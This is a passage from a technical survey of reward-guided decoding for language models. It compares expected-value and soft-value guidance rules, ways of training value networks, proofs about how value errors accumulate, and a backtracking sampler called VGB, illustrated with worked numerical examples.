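exp(V(s)/η) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp(r(s, a)/η) · exp(V(s′)/η)

The last factor has the same form as the left side, one token later. Repeating the substitution until the text ends multiplies the reward factors together and turns the nested sums into one average over the base model's completions:

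V(s) = η · log( average of exp(total reward/η) )

Like the reweighting of whole responses, this step requires deterministic transitions.

The soft value at a prefix therefore depends only on the distribution of final rewards when the base model finishes the text. A network that predicts this distribution can give the soft value at any η without retraining, and it can be trained without using its own estimates at later tokens as targets. If the reward is either 0 or 1, the distribution is determined by the probability p that the reward is 1, and the soft value is η · log(1 − p + p · exp(1/η)).

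The expected value is a good substitute for the soft value when η is large, because the soft value is then approximately the mean reward plus the variance divided by 2η. As η shrinks towards zero, the soft value approaches the highest reward that the base model has any chance of reaching. The expected value is the same at every η and contains no information about the spread of rewards.

### A tree where the two rules disagree

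Zhou and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tree of two choices. The first is between left and right. Going left always gives a reward of 0.1. After going right, the base model picks a path worth 1 with probability 0.05 and a path worth 0 otherwise, so the expected value on the right is only 0.05.

Suppose the base model is equally likely to go left or right, and η = 0.1. The expected-value rule multiplies the probabilities of going left and right by exp(1) and exp(0.5), or 2.72 and 1.65, so the probability of going left becomes about 62%. The soft rule multiplies the probability of going right by 0.05 · exp(10) + 0.95, or about 1,102, which corresponds to a soft value of 0.70. Under this rule, the probability of going left is about 0.25%.

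The expected-value rule undervalues the right branch because it forecasts the second choice as the base model would make it. When the guided decoder actually gets there, it picks the path worth 1 with probability 0.999. (The two rules coincide at this point, since the next step ends the text.)

| Policy | Goes left | Average reward | KL over both choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 0.075 | 0 |
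| Expected-value rule, η = 0.1 | 62% | 0.44 | 1.16 |
| Soft rule, η = 0.1 | 0.25% | 0.997 | 3.65 |
| Soft rule, η = 0.259 | 31% | 0.53 | 1.16 |

The soft rule prefers the gamble only when η is below about 0.73. At η = 1, the right branch has a soft value of about 0.08, below the 0.1 on the left, because the KL penalty for forcing an unlikely path exceeds the reward.

Zhou and colleagues prove two theorems about this tree, both for the limit of unlimited guidance strength (η → 0). The first is that the expected-value rule always goes left and earns 0.1, while the soft rule always goes right and earns 1. Stronger guidance can therefore make the expected-value rule worse. With equal base odds, its average reward peaks at about 0.47, near η = 0.15, and then falls towards 0.1 as guidance gets stronger.

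The second theorem compares KL divergences from the base model. If the base model goes left with probability p_L and right with probability p_R, the expected-value rule's divergence tends to ln(1/p_L) and the soft rule's to ln(1/p_R). So when the base model rarely goes left, the expected-value rule has a large divergence and reaches only the smaller reward. However, the theorem covers only the first choice. The soft rule also has to force a path with a probability of 0.05, which adds ln 20 (about 3.0) to its divergence. Over both choices, the expected-value rule has the larger divergence only if p_L is below 1/21.

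Zhou and colleagues conclude that the soft rule generally has both higher reward and lower KL. The table shows that this need not hold at a shared η, where the soft rule has a higher reward but also a higher KL from the base model. Because the soft rule is optimal, no policy with the same KL has a higher average reward. At a KL of 1.16, for example, the average reward is 0.53 for the soft rule and 0.44 for the expected-value rule.

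### The step that fails in the sequence-level proof

Han and colleagues present the expected-value rule as the solution to the sequence-level problem, but the tree is a counterexample to that as a general claim. Their derivation starts from the performance difference lemma, a correct identity that equates a new policy's gain over the base model with the average sum of Q(s, a) − V(s) over the tokens the new policy writes, where Q and V are the base model's values. They then optimise the choice at one position in isolation, although it affects which choices come later.

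In the tree, the base model's expected reward is 0.075. Going left contributes 0.1 − 0.075 = 0.025, and going right contributes 0.05 − 0.075 = −0.025. But a policy that goes right can then take the path worth 1, which contributes a further 0.95. The derivation sets the probability of going right without counting this 0.95.

Han and colleagues also assume that the base model needs only a small modification, which makes the rule more reasonable in practice. When η is large enough, later choices stay close to the base model's, so the expected value is a fair forecast.

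### Rewards of 0 or 1

The reversal in the tree depends on the intermediate reward of 0.1. When every response earns either 0 or 1, the expected value and the soft value both increase with the probability of success, so they rank tokens in the same order. Blockwise guidance with exact values would then keep the same block whichever of the two it used.

Tokenwise guidance would still differ, because it depends on the gaps between values. At η = 0.1, the expected-value rule favours a token with a 90% chance of success over one with a 10% chance by a factor of about 3,000, while the soft rule favours it by a factor of 9. Between tokens with success rates of 1% and 0.1%, the factor is 1.09 under the expected-value rule and 9.6 under the soft rule. Compared with the sequence-level optimum, the expected-value rule favours the better token too strongly when success is likely and barely favours it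 when success is rare.

The first tendency fits Zhou and colleagues' results on school math problems. As they strengthened the guidance, the expected-value rule's KL rose steeply and its accuracy eventually fell below the base model's.

### Values from an aligned model

*Transfer Q* (Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different replacement for the expected value under the base model. Its method, transfer decoding, uses a model already fine-tuned for the desired reward, for example with DPO. This aligned model completes the response after each of ten candidate tokens, and the reward model's score for each completed response serves as that token's Q-value.

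Chakraborty and colleagues define the target of this estimate as the highest expected reward that any policy could reach, with no penalty for departing from the base model. The soft value is the best expected reward after subtracting such a penalty, so it can never exceed that target. On the right branch of the tree at η = 0.1, the expected value under the base model is 0.05, the soft value is 0.70 and the unpenalised best is 1. A model fine-tuned to the exact optimum at that temperature would average a reward of 0.999 there. An estimate from its completions would therefore be close to the intended target but overstate the soft value by 0.30, which is η times the KL divergence.

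The method also changes the other term in the formula, because the decoder reweights the aligned model's probabilities and its KL penalty measures distance from the aligned model. Formally, this is controlled decoding with the aligned model in place of the base model, and the Q-value again assumes that guidance stops after one token. The assumption causes less error here, because a well-aligned model will choose good continuations without further guidance. But the results are mainly evidence about the aligned model's logits, which already contain a correction for the reward.

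Chakraborty and colleagues prove that the method's average reward falls short of the best possible by at most β · KL(best policy ‖ base model) minus a nonnegative term from the decoding step, where β is the temperature used in fine-tuning. In the tree, the best policy always takes a path that the base model follows with probability 0.025, so the KL divergence is ln 40, or about 3.69. At β = 0.1, the shortfall is therefore at most 0.37. Chakraborty and colleagues also bound the guided model's divergence from the base model, but that bound grows in proportion to response length, so it guarantees little for long texts.

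If the available model was aligned to a different reward, they correct for the mismatch by weighting its completions in proportion to exp((r − r_BL)/β), where r is the desired reward and r_BL is the reward the model was tuned for. This gives more weight to completions that the desired reward favours more than the old one does.

### Adding several rewards

An advantage of expected values is that they can be combined. The expected value of a weighted sum of rewards is the weighted sum of their expected values, as long as they all use the same base model. Han and colleagues used this property to combine three separately trained value networks for summaries, covering faithfulness to the source, coverage of the main ideas, and conciseness, and the combined decoder improved all three. Mudgal and colleagues combined a scorer for helpfulness and harmlessness with a length penalty, because the scorer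 alone made responses longer. The penalty kept the length steady but lowered the win rate.

Later systems start from the same weighted sum. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) computes one expected value per reward and sets the weights through a max-min game at each decoding step, instead of fixing them in advance. *Merge and Guide* (2025) calls the weighted sum a standard approach but notes that it requires a separate pass through every value network at each step. It merges the networks' parameters before decoding so that the decoder runs only one network.

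The soft value of a sum of rewards is not, in general, the sum of their soft values. Suppose that half of the completions from a prefix are brief but not thorough, the other half are thorough but not brief, and each quality earns a reward of 1. At η = 0.2, each reward has a soft value of 0.86, and the two sum to 1.73. But every completion earns a total of exactly 1, so the true soft value is 1. The sum is too high because each soft value gives most weight to the completions that score best on its own reward, and here those are different completions. If every completion from a second prefix earns 0.7 for each quality, the true soft value and the sum are both 1.4. Adding soft values would therefore favour the first prefix, even though every completion from the second earns a higher total reward.

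For two rewards at full weight, the sum of the soft Q-values differs from the correct value by η times the log of a ratio. The ratio is the average of exp(r₁/η) · exp(r₂/η) over the base model's completions, divided by the product of the separate averages, so the sum is exact when the two exponentials are uncorrelated across those completions. For weights that add up to 1, *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses Hölder's inequality to prove that the weighted sum of soft Q-values is never below the correct value.

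Robotics researchers met this problem earlier, when they tried to combine skills without retraining. In *Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2018), Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues averaged the soft Q-functions of separate skills so that a robot could, for example, stack Lego blocks while avoiding an obstacle. They acknowledged that the average is not the combined task's Q-function, and bounded the loss by a measure of how much the two original policies disagree. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (2018) derives the exact term to subtract from the average, which adds up that disagreement over all future steps. *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) finds that the average is exact for a single step and that the error grows with the number of steps remaining.

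Under the additive identity, soft corrections applied one after another add exactly, provided that the correction for each new reward is computed relative to the policy that earlier corrections have already guided. In the example of brief and thorough completions, the first correction is 0.86. After guidance towards brevity, only 0.7% of completions are thorough, and the second correction is 0.14, which gives the correct total of 1. Two value networks trained separately on the same base model do not provide this second correction.

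### What a failure of the expected-value rule implies

The calculations for the tree are the same wherever the base probabilities came from. Even if the base model had been trained to optimality on an earlier reward plus entropy, so that its logits were soft Q-values for that reward, the expected-value rule would still go left 62% of the time at η = 0.1. The rule fails because it adds the wrong correction to the logits, so its failure is not evidence against reading the base model's logits as soft Q-values.

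Using an expected value in place of a soft value is less likely to explain a failure when the rewards vary little compared with η. If their standard deviation is 0.1 and η = 1, the two values differ by only about 0.005, so poor results must have another cause. Poor results also need another explanation when the decoder already uses a learned soft value, and the first one to check is error in the value network.

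## How the value function is learned

A partial response has no score of its own, so training a value network requires choosing a number for it to predict. That number can come from the score of the finished response, the network's own prediction one token later, or people's comparisons between responses. The training text matters too, because a network that is accurate on one kind of partial response may be inaccurate on another.

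### Regression on finished responses

The simplest approach labels every prefix with the score that the complete response went on to receive. In the version that Mudgal and colleagues call CD-FUDGE, after Yang and Klein's system, the base model writes a response y to a training prompt, a reward model scores it, and the value network V minimises

½ · Σ_t ( V(first t tokens of y) − r(y) )²

A good opening gets a low label whenever the rest of the response is bad, so individual labels can be far from the opening's expected value. But the prediction that minimizes the mean squared error is the average label, which is the expected value. Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, training on these noisy labels converges to a stationary point of the same loss with the true expected values as labels.

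The proof assumes that the base model generated the responses. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, also train a network to predict the final score from every prefix, but they use existing text annotated for the desired attribute. Their network therefore learns to predict scores based on how the writers of that text tend to finish, and the base model may finish differently.

The other weakness is that the labels are noisy. Long prefixes almost never recur, so the network usually has only one label for each and must average over similar prefixes.

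### Bootstrapping from the next token

Mudgal and colleagues' second method, CD-Q, takes its labels from the network's own predictions one token later, a technique known as bootstrapping. The target for an unfinished prefix s is

target(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · V(s followed by a)

At the end marker, the target is the actual reward. The true expected value satisfies this equation, and training reduces the squared difference between the two sides while holding the target constant.

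In the customer-complaint example, the target for "We" is 0.70 · 0.2 + 0.25 · 0.6 + 0.05 · 0.9, or 0.335, whichever word comes next in the training text. Because the target averages over the base model's next-token distribution, the text can come from any source, including old logs or another model. However, computing the target requires the base model's next-token probabilities throughout training.

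Bootstrapped labels are less noisy than final scores, but they pass errors back to earlier tokens. An overestimate at token 50 enters the target for token 49, then the target for token 48, and so on. Han and colleagues' Value Augmented Sampling uses a standard compromise, TD(λ), in which λ sets how much the label relies on the final reward versus predictions at later tokens.

### ILQL: optimistic values from a fixed dataset

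CD-FUDGE and CD-Q estimate the expected value under the base model, which is the wrong target when guidance is strong. Snell and colleagues designed ILQL to estimate what better choices could achieve, using only a fixed set of scored texts and generating nothing during training. Their network is a transformer with separate outputs, or heads, for Q and V. Apart from a discount on later rewards, the Q head minimises

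( r(s, a) + V(s followed by a) − Q(s, a) )²

The V head is trained with an asymmetric loss on the difference u = Q(s, a) − V(s). The loss is τ · u² when u is positive and (1 − τ) · u² when u is negative. At τ = 0.5 this is ordinary regression, and V is the average Q-value of the tokens that follow the prefix in the data. A larger τ penalises underestimates more than overestimates, which moves V towards the highest of those Q-values. If two tokens follow a prefix equally often, with Q-values of 1 and 0, the loss is smallest at V = τ. The Q head then learns this higher value for the preceding token, so a good choice late in the text also raises the values of the tokens that led to it.

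The soft value also lies between the average and the maximum, but follows a different formula. At η = 0.2, the soft value of the fifty-fifty prefix is 0.86, which ILQL would reproduce with τ = 0.86. If the better token has a probability of only 0.05, the soft value is 0.42, but ILQL with the same τ gives about 0.24. No single τ matches a given η at every prefix, so even a perfectly trained ILQL network does not supply the correction that the additive identity requires.

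ILQL also needs protection against tokens that never follow a given prefix in the data. The imitation model leaves them a little probability, and nothing in the losses above stops their Q-values from being far too high. Snell and colleagues add a conservatism term:

α · ( −log [ exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(Q(s, b)) ] )

ILQL's training loss includes a conservative term, weighted by α, that lowers the Q-values of tokens that do not appear in the data. This term is the usual next-token loss with Q-values in place of logits. Minimising it alone would make each Q-value equal to the token's log-probability in the data, plus a constant for the prefix. Part of what ILQL adds to the logits may therefore duplicate information already in them, so an improvement over the imitation model need not come entirely from predicted reward. Snell and colleagues had to tune α carefully when they decoded from the Q-values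 alone, but almost any small value worked once they included the imitation model's logits.

V cancels when the decoder adds β · (Q − V) to the language model's logits, so it matters only in training, where it supplies the targets for Q. The method that ILQL extends trains a new policy on examples weighted by exp(β · (Q − V)). Snell and colleagues chose to adjust the logits instead because they found such training unstable for language models.

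### Fitting the whole distribution of rewards

To obtain the soft value, Q♯, the system of Zhou and colleagues, fits the distribution of the base model's final rewards. When the reward is 0 or 1, the network outputs a probability of success p and minimises

−r · log p − (1 − r) · log(1 − p)

For other rewards, it divides the range into bins, assigns each bin a probability, and minimises the negative log-probability of the bin that contains the actual reward. The labels are final rewards, as in CD-FUDGE.

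One could instead train a network to predict the average of exp(r/η) directly. But at η = 0.1, a failure would be labelled 1 and a success about 22,000, so a few successes would dominate the squared error. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments on maths problems, a version trained with squared error was one to two percentage points less accurate than the distributional version.

They sampled 16 responses per question and discarded every question whose responses were all correct or all wrong. This filter slightly distorts the success rates in the data. If the base model solves a question one time in 16 on average, the question is kept only when at least one sample is correct. When it is kept, an average of about 9.7% of its samples are correct, instead of 6.25%.

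### The gap between training text and guided text

A value network trained only on text sampled from the base model must later score text that guidance has changed. The mismatch between the two kinds of text grows quickly with length. If guidance doubles the probability of each of 20 successive tokens, the resulting prefix is about a million times less likely under the base model than under guided decoding. The training data may therefore contain nothing similar to the prefixes where the decoder relies on the network most.

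To train on prefixes like those the decoder will meet, Zhou and colleagues generate each training response with two models. The guided model generates tokens up to a randomly chosen position, and the base model generates the rest. The final reward labels the prefixes from that position on. Because the ending is still an ordinary sample from the base model, as the formula for the soft value requires, the target stays the same as guidance improves, and data from earlier rounds remain valid. A second round of data raised accuracy by about one point, and further rounds brought no major gain.

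In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) have the guided model write entire responses for training. Their method, iterative value refinement, begins like CD-FUDGE, except that the base model writes four responses to each prompt, which reduces the noise in the labels. They train a value network on these responses, use it to guide the base model, collect four new responses per prompt, and train on those in the same way. The label for each prefix is the final reward of the guided response that contains it.

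This changes the target as well as the training text. The second-round values are expected rewards under the first round's guided model, and using them can correct the failure of the expected-value rule in Zhou and colleagues' tree. In that tree, the left branch always gives a reward of 0.1, and on the right branch the base model reaches a reward of 1 with probability 0.05. At η = 0.1, the first round's guided model reaches that reward almost every time, so the second-round value of the right branch is 0.999 and the decoder correctly chooses that branch.

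But the new labels omit the KL penalty that the guided model incurs after the prefix. At η = 1, the guided model gets the reward of 1 on the right branch with probability 0.125, so the second round values the right branch at 0.125 and the left at 0.1. This ranks the branches in the wrong order, because the right branch's soft value is only 0.08. Subtracting η · log(π/π_ref) for each later token from the label, where π is the guided model, would correct the error in this example.

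Liu and colleagues stopped after two rounds because a third added little. The second round raised the average reward from about 2.8 to 3.1 in dialogue, but only from 4.25 to 4.3 in summarisation, where the first round had already produced most of the gain over earlier methods. They estimate that the full procedure uses eight times the training compute of CD-FUDGE and half that of DPO. Its advantage over CD-FUDGE therefore comes from more data as well as better-matched data.

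### Reward models trained only on whole responses

Some decoders skip value training and apply an ordinary reward model to each partial response. ARGS, by Khanov and colleagues, works this way. Its reward model learns from pairs of complete responses by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss,

−log σ( r(preferred response) − r(rejected response) )

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns the difference in scores into the predicted probability of the human choice.

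Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, prove that a reward model trained only on complete responses can give partial responses any scores. They write the score of a response as the sum of its token rewards. The training data constrain only the total for a complete response, and infinitely many sequences of token rewards have the same total. For example, the scores after each token of a three-token response could be 0, 0 and 2, or 5, −3 and 2, and the loss would be the same. If every partial score is zero, the decoder follows the base model exactly until the last token.

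This freedom is more harmful than the free offset in a language model's logits because it can shift the scores of competing tokens by different amounts and so change which token the decoder favours.

The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network might still generalise sensibly from whole responses to partial ones. Rashid and colleagues checked this with 40 pairs of summaries, cut to different lengths. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair. The reward model agreed with them on 80% of pairs when the summaries were complete, but on only 50% at a quarter of full length, 43% at half and 50% at three quarters. Agreement on partial text was no better than chance, as the theorem allows, although each figure is based on only about ten pairs.

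Rashid and colleagues also apply their criticism to Deng and Raffel's *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, but the theorem does not apply to that paper's loss, which covers every prefix.

### Training on prefixes, and the ratio of two policies

Rashid and colleagues fix this by applying the Bradley–Terry loss to prefixes of every length. If people preferred one response to another, training treats the first i tokens of the preferred response as preferred to the first i tokens of the other. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the difference between two prefix scores becomes the log-odds that a continuation of one is preferred to a continuation of the other in the dataset. Training needs neither samples nor probabilities from the base model, so one reward model can guide many base models.

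The resulting decoder still does not sample from a single optimal policy. For each length i, there is a distribution over prefixes that optimally trades the prefix score against the KL penalty:

π_i(first i tokens) ∝ π_ref(first i tokens) · exp( r(first i tokens)/η )

Rashid and colleagues show that the decoder's probability for token i is proportional to the probability π_i assigns to the prefix ending in token i, divided by the probability π_{i−1} assigns to the prefix before it. If both probabilities came from one policy over complete responses, the ratio would be that policy's next-token probability. But each length has its own optimal policy, and these policies generally assign different probabilities to the tokens they share.

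They agree when summing π_i over its last token gives π_{i−1}, which requires

exp( r(s)/η ) = c · Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · exp( r(s followed by a)/η )

with the same c for all prefixes of a given length. Apart from c, this is the soft Bellman equation for an end-of-text reward. So the ratio reduces to one optimal policy when the prefix scores are soft values, up to a constant for each length, and log-odds of winning a comparison have no general reason to satisfy that condition.

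Computing the exact next-token probabilities of the full-response optimum is intractable because it requires a sum over exponentially many continuations. Rashid and colleagues therefore describe the ratio as a necessary compromise, but a network can learn to estimate the sum from samples, as in Q♯. They also argue that no length's optimum is better than another's, but the full-length optimum is the relevant one for a user who cares about the finished response.

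### Taking the best continuation as the target

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation*, find a further problem with the labels that openings inherit from full responses. Suppose the best response beats response B, but B beats two poor responses that begin with the same words as the best one. This shared opening then loses two of its three comparisons with B's opening, so the network gives it the lower score, even though it can lead to the best response.

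They make a similar complaint about expected values. In their example, the base model continues one prefix to a reward of 6 or −6 with equal probability, and another always to a reward of 4. The expected values are 0 and 4, so controlled decoding favours the prefix that cannot reach 6. Their method, FaRMA, instead gives each prefix the reward of its best possible completion. It alternates between the Bradley–Terry loss on complete responses and the loss

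½ · ( V(s) − max_a V(s followed by a) )²

on prefixes of preferred responses. The network outputs a score for every possible next token at once, so finding the maximum takes a single pass.

The 2025 paper concludes that a value should not depend on the base model. That follows only if reward is the sole goal and departures from the base model are not penalized. The soft value also ranks the prefix that can reach a reward of 6 higher when η is below about 3, but with a heavier penalty it ranks the prefix with a certain reward of 4 higher. FaRMA's target gives the same score to a prefix from which the base model finds the best response every time and one from which it does so once in a million attempts.

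Maximising over the whole vocabulary can pick out estimation errors, because the highest of tens of thousands of estimates is likely to be too high. ILQL limits this risk by learning V from tokens in the data and by using the lower of two Q estimates. FaRMA's two losses include no comparable safeguard.

### Values from a pair of language models

A value function can also come from two ordinary language models, one tuned on preferences and the other its untuned starting point. If the tuned model is optimal for some reward at temperature η, then at each prefix

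η · log( π_tuned(a | s) / π_untuned(a | s) ) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q and V are soft values relative to the untuned model. With an end-of-text reward, Q(s, a) is the soft value of the next prefix. Adding the equation over all the tokens written so far therefore cancels every intermediate value, and the total is the soft value of the current prefix minus that of the prompt. No separate value head is necessary.

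*Weak-to-Strong Search* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this total to steer a large model with two small ones. The large model samples several short continuations of each partial response, and the search keeps the extended responses with the highest total log-ratio. In one setting, it keeps four partial responses and samples four five-token continuations of each. Because the small models only score text, they can use a different vocabulary from the large model, and the search doesn't need the large model's probabilities.

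Preference tuning usually compares whole responses, but in principle it doesn't leave the scores of partial responses arbitrary, because a language model's probabilities must add up to 1 at every prefix. For the log-ratio, this requirement is the soft Bellman equation in another form. The probabilities of all complete responses therefore determine the probability of every prefix, whereas a scalar reward model has no such constraint. In practice, preference data cover only a few responses per prompt, which leaves much of the tuned model's distribution undetermined.

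The log-ratio describes what the small untuned model could achieve, while the additive identity requires values based on the large model's completions. The two may be similar for politeness or sentiment. In difficult mathematics, however, a small model that almost always fails reveals little about which steps would help a larger one succeed.

When the models share a vocabulary, the decoder can add the log-ratio to the large model's log-probabilities token by token, as in proxy tuning. A multiplier of 1 on the log-ratio corresponds to the temperature used in tuning. Doubling the multiplier does not give the exact rule for half that temperature, because the soft values also change with the temperature. *Weak-to-Strong Search* tried five multipliers between ¼ and 4 for this tokenwise baseline and reported the best of the five results.

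### What each method needs

In the table, k is the number of candidate tokens the decoder scores at each step. The last column counts value network passes for tokenwise guidance, which are in addition to one pass of the base model.

| Method | What the value estimates | Training data | Base-model access in training | Value passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CD-FUDGE | Expected reward under the base model | Scored base-model responses | Samples | 1 or k |
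| CD-Q | Expected reward under the base model | Scored text from any source | Next-token probabilities | 1 or k |
| ILQL | Reward after better choices found in the data | Fixed set of scored texts | None | 1 |
| Q♯ | Distribution of rewards under the base model | Responses begun by the guided model and finished by the base model | Samples and probabilities, each round | 1 for 20 candidates |
| Iterative value refinement | Expected reward under the previous guided model | Scored responses from the base model, then the guided model | Samples and probabilities, each round | k |
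| ARGS | Undefined for partial text | Pairs of whole responses | None | k |
| Prefix preferences | Log-odds that a continuation wins a comparison | Pairs cut to every length | None | k |
| FaRMA | Reward of the best completion | Pairs of whole responses, plus prefixes of preferred ones | None | 1 |
| Log-ratio | Soft value relative to the small untuned model | Preference pairs, or an existing pair of models | None | 2 small-model passes |

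The entry "1 or k" means that a Q-type network needs one pass and a V-type network needs k. The difference can be large. In the 2025 paper by Rashid and colleagues, controlled decoding with ten candidates called its value network about 603 times per summary, while FaRMA called its network about 53 times.

Better engineering reduces the extra compute needed to score candidate tokens. Deng and Raffel use a network that reads only from left to right, so it can store its work on the existing text and process only the new token for each candidate. For Q♯, Zhou, Wang and colleagues feed the 20 most likely tokens to the network together and prevent them from influencing one another, which gives the same values as scoring them separately but takes only one extra pass. The extra compute, as a share of the base model's, also depends on the relative sizes of the models. Rashid and colleagues' 2024 paper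 estimates that scoring ten candidates with the same small reward model adds 0.47 times the base model's compute when the base model has 7 billion parameters, but 4.3 times when it is the much smaller GPT-2 Large.

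## Proofs about how value errors accumulate

A decoder uses its value network at every token, so small errors can affect all 1,000 token choices in a 1,000-token response. Rohatgi and colleagues worked out when such errors accumulate and what a better decoder can do about them. They write the soft value as η · log W(s), where W(s) is the average of exp(r/η) over the base model's completions of s. The decoding rule becomes π(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · W(s followed by a). For a yes-or-no constraint, they replace exp(r/η) with 1 for responses that meet it and 0 for those that don't, so W(s) is the probability that the base model will meet the constraint from s.

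An estimate Ŵ has a multiplicative error of at most ε if Ŵ(s)/W(s) always lies between 1/(1 + ε) and 1 + ε. The corresponding error in the soft value is at most η · log(1 + ε). At η = 0.1, keeping the multiplicative error within 10% requires a soft value within about 0.0095 of the truth, so strong guidance requires very accurate values.

### Why accurate values shorten the search

Suppose a base model writes the letters a, b and c with equal probability, and the target is its distribution over responses that contain no c. At each position, the target gives a and b a probability of 1/2, which is 1.5 times the base probability. The token-level coverage coefficient is the largest ratio of target to base probability over all prefixes and tokens, here 1.5. The sequence-level coefficient is the largest ratio for a complete response, here 1.5^H for H letters, or about 4 × 10^17 when H = 100. A large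 value of either coefficient means that the base model gives some token or response much less probability than the target does.

The two coefficients determine how much sampling is needed to reject whole responses and to reject single tokens using exact values. At 100 letters, the first method takes about 4 × 10^17 complete attempts, while the second takes about 150 draws of a letter. Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that any method that sees rewards only for complete responses needs, in the worst case, an amount of work at least proportional to the sequence-level coefficient, so a better search method cannot make up for the missing token values.

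### Two small errors with large effects

Now suppose Ŵ is exact except that it is 10% too high for every prefix ending in a. The decoder then writes a with probability 1.1/2.1, or about 0.524. In 100 letters, it produces 52.4 a's on average instead of 50, a difference well within random variation (the standard deviation is 5). In 10,000 letters, it produces 5,238 on average instead of 5,000, a difference nearly five times the standard deviation of 50.

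Total variation distance measures the damage. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The distance is about 0.19 at 100 letters, 0.55 at 1,000 and 0.98 at 10,000. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that it grows at least in proportion to ε√H until it nears its maximum of 1.

The guided text still never contains a c, so measuring average reward would not reveal the error. The error changes only which acceptable responses appear. In a real system, a similar bias might favour a particular length or style unrelated to the reward.

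In the second example, the base model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, the reward is the fraction of 1s, and η = 1/H, so the target writes 1 with probability 0.73. The estimate for each prefix is the exact value of that prefix without its last token. This estimate is always within a factor of two of the true value, but it is the same for both candidate tokens, so it doesn't change their relative probabilities, and the decoder samples from the base model. The average reward stays at 0.5, while the best policy reaches 0.73, or 0.62 after the KL penalty.

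The late value still indicates whether the previous token was a good choice, but a decoder that can only add tokens cannot act on that information.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if every soft Q-value is within δ of its true value, whatever the kind of error, the guided policy's reward minus penalty is at most 2Hδ below the optimum. With the error of 0.0095 above and 100 tokens, this bound is 1.9, which is uninformative when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

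### Errors that do not accumulate

The probability of a complete response shows where the accumulation comes from. Let M(s) be the average of Ŵ one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities:

M(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a | s) · Ŵ(s followed by a)

The decoder gives each token its base probability times Ŵ of the new prefix, divided by M of the old one. Multiplying these over a response y and regrouping the factors gives

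guided probability of y = π_ref(y) · Ŵ(y)/M(prompt) · Π_s Ŵ(s)/M(s)

where the product runs over the unfinished prefixes of y after the prompt. With exact values, Ŵ(s) equals M(s) and every factor in the product is 1. In the letter example, each prefix ending in a contributes a factor of 1.1/1.05, or 1.048, and each one ending in b contributes 0.952. These factors multiply as the text gets longer.

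An estimate is consistent if Ŵ(s) = M(s) at every unfinished prefix, which is the soft Bellman equation in exponential form. A consistent estimate can be wrong for the intended reward, but it is right for some other reward, and the decoder samples exactly from that reward's target. If a consistent estimate is within a factor κ of the true value, Rohatgi and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the decoder's distribution and the intended target by √(2 log κ) at any length. Without consistency, their bound is H times larger, where H is the length in tokens. At κ = 1.01, the bound for consistent estimates is 0.14, while the general bound exceeds 1, the largest possible distance, beyond seven tokens.

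The ratio of a tuned language model's probabilities to an untuned model's is automatically consistent when the untuned model is also the base model. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this explains reports of such ratios guiding individual tokens better than separately trained value networks. Consistency prevents the decoder from adding errors, but it does not remove errors made in training, so κ can still grow with length. If the tuned model's probabilities are 1% too high at each of 500 tokens, the ratio for the complete response is too high by a factor of about 145.

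Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, measure the departure from consistency directly with a Bellman error ε, where 1 + ε is the largest factor by which Ŵ(s) and M(s) differ. If the final values are correct, the total variation distance after T tokens is at most 2Tε. The letter example has a Bellman error of 5%, so the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance, at ten letters, although the actual distance at 100 letters is only 0.19. The bound is loose here because it covers cases where all the errors reinforce one another, whereas the factors for a and b partly cancel.

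### What consistency implies about the base logits

Suppose a value network is inconsistent but its final values are correct. Taking logarithms in the formula for the guided probability shows that the decoder then samples exactly from the target for the intended reward plus an unintended reward of η · log(Ŵ(s)/M(s)) at each unfinished prefix s. By the additive identity, the combined scores are soft Q-values for the sum of the base model's implied reward, the intended reward and the unintended one.

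The base logits satisfy the soft Bellman equation for their implied reward by construction, so they do not create the unintended reward. Ordinary regression does not enforce this consistency in a separate value network. When guidance deteriorates on long responses, the added term may therefore be the cause, and the failure alone is not evidence against reading the base logits as a soft Q prior. Their consistency is not evidence for that reading either, since all logits have it.

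Consistency also depends on which base model the value network is paired with, because M(s) uses the base model's probabilities. A value network that is consistent with one base model will generally be inconsistent with another.

### Backtracking through the tree of prefixes

VGB, the algorithm that Rohatgi and colleagues propose, can delete tokens as well as add them. It treats every possible prefix as a node in a tree, with the prompt at the root and complete responses at the leaves. Starting from the prompt, it repeats these steps:

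1. With probability 1/2, stay at the current prefix s. This pause is a technical device that ensures the walk settles into a stable distribution.
2. Otherwise, give the option of deleting the last token a weight of Ŵ(s), and give each possible next token a weight of π_ref(a | s) · Ŵ(s followed by a).
3. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.

The algorithm has nothing to delete when it is at the prompt, and its only move from a complete response is to delete. After a fixed number of steps, it returns the current text if it is complete and otherwise starts again.

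In the letter example, when VGB moves from an unfinished prefix, it deletes the last letter 51.2% of the time if that letter is a and 48.8% of the time if it is b. The overestimate that makes the decoder write a too often also makes it delete a more often.

The correction is exact because each connection in the tree has the same weight in both directions. The weight for adding token a to prefix s, times the base probability of s, equals the base probability of the longer prefix times its Ŵ. The weight for deleting that token, times the base probability of the longer prefix, equals the same product. In the long run, such a random walk visits each node in proportion to the total weight of its connections. A complete response has only one connection, with weight π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/η), which is its weight in the target. Errors at unfinished prefixes therefore affect how long the walk takes,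 but not its eventual distribution over complete responses.

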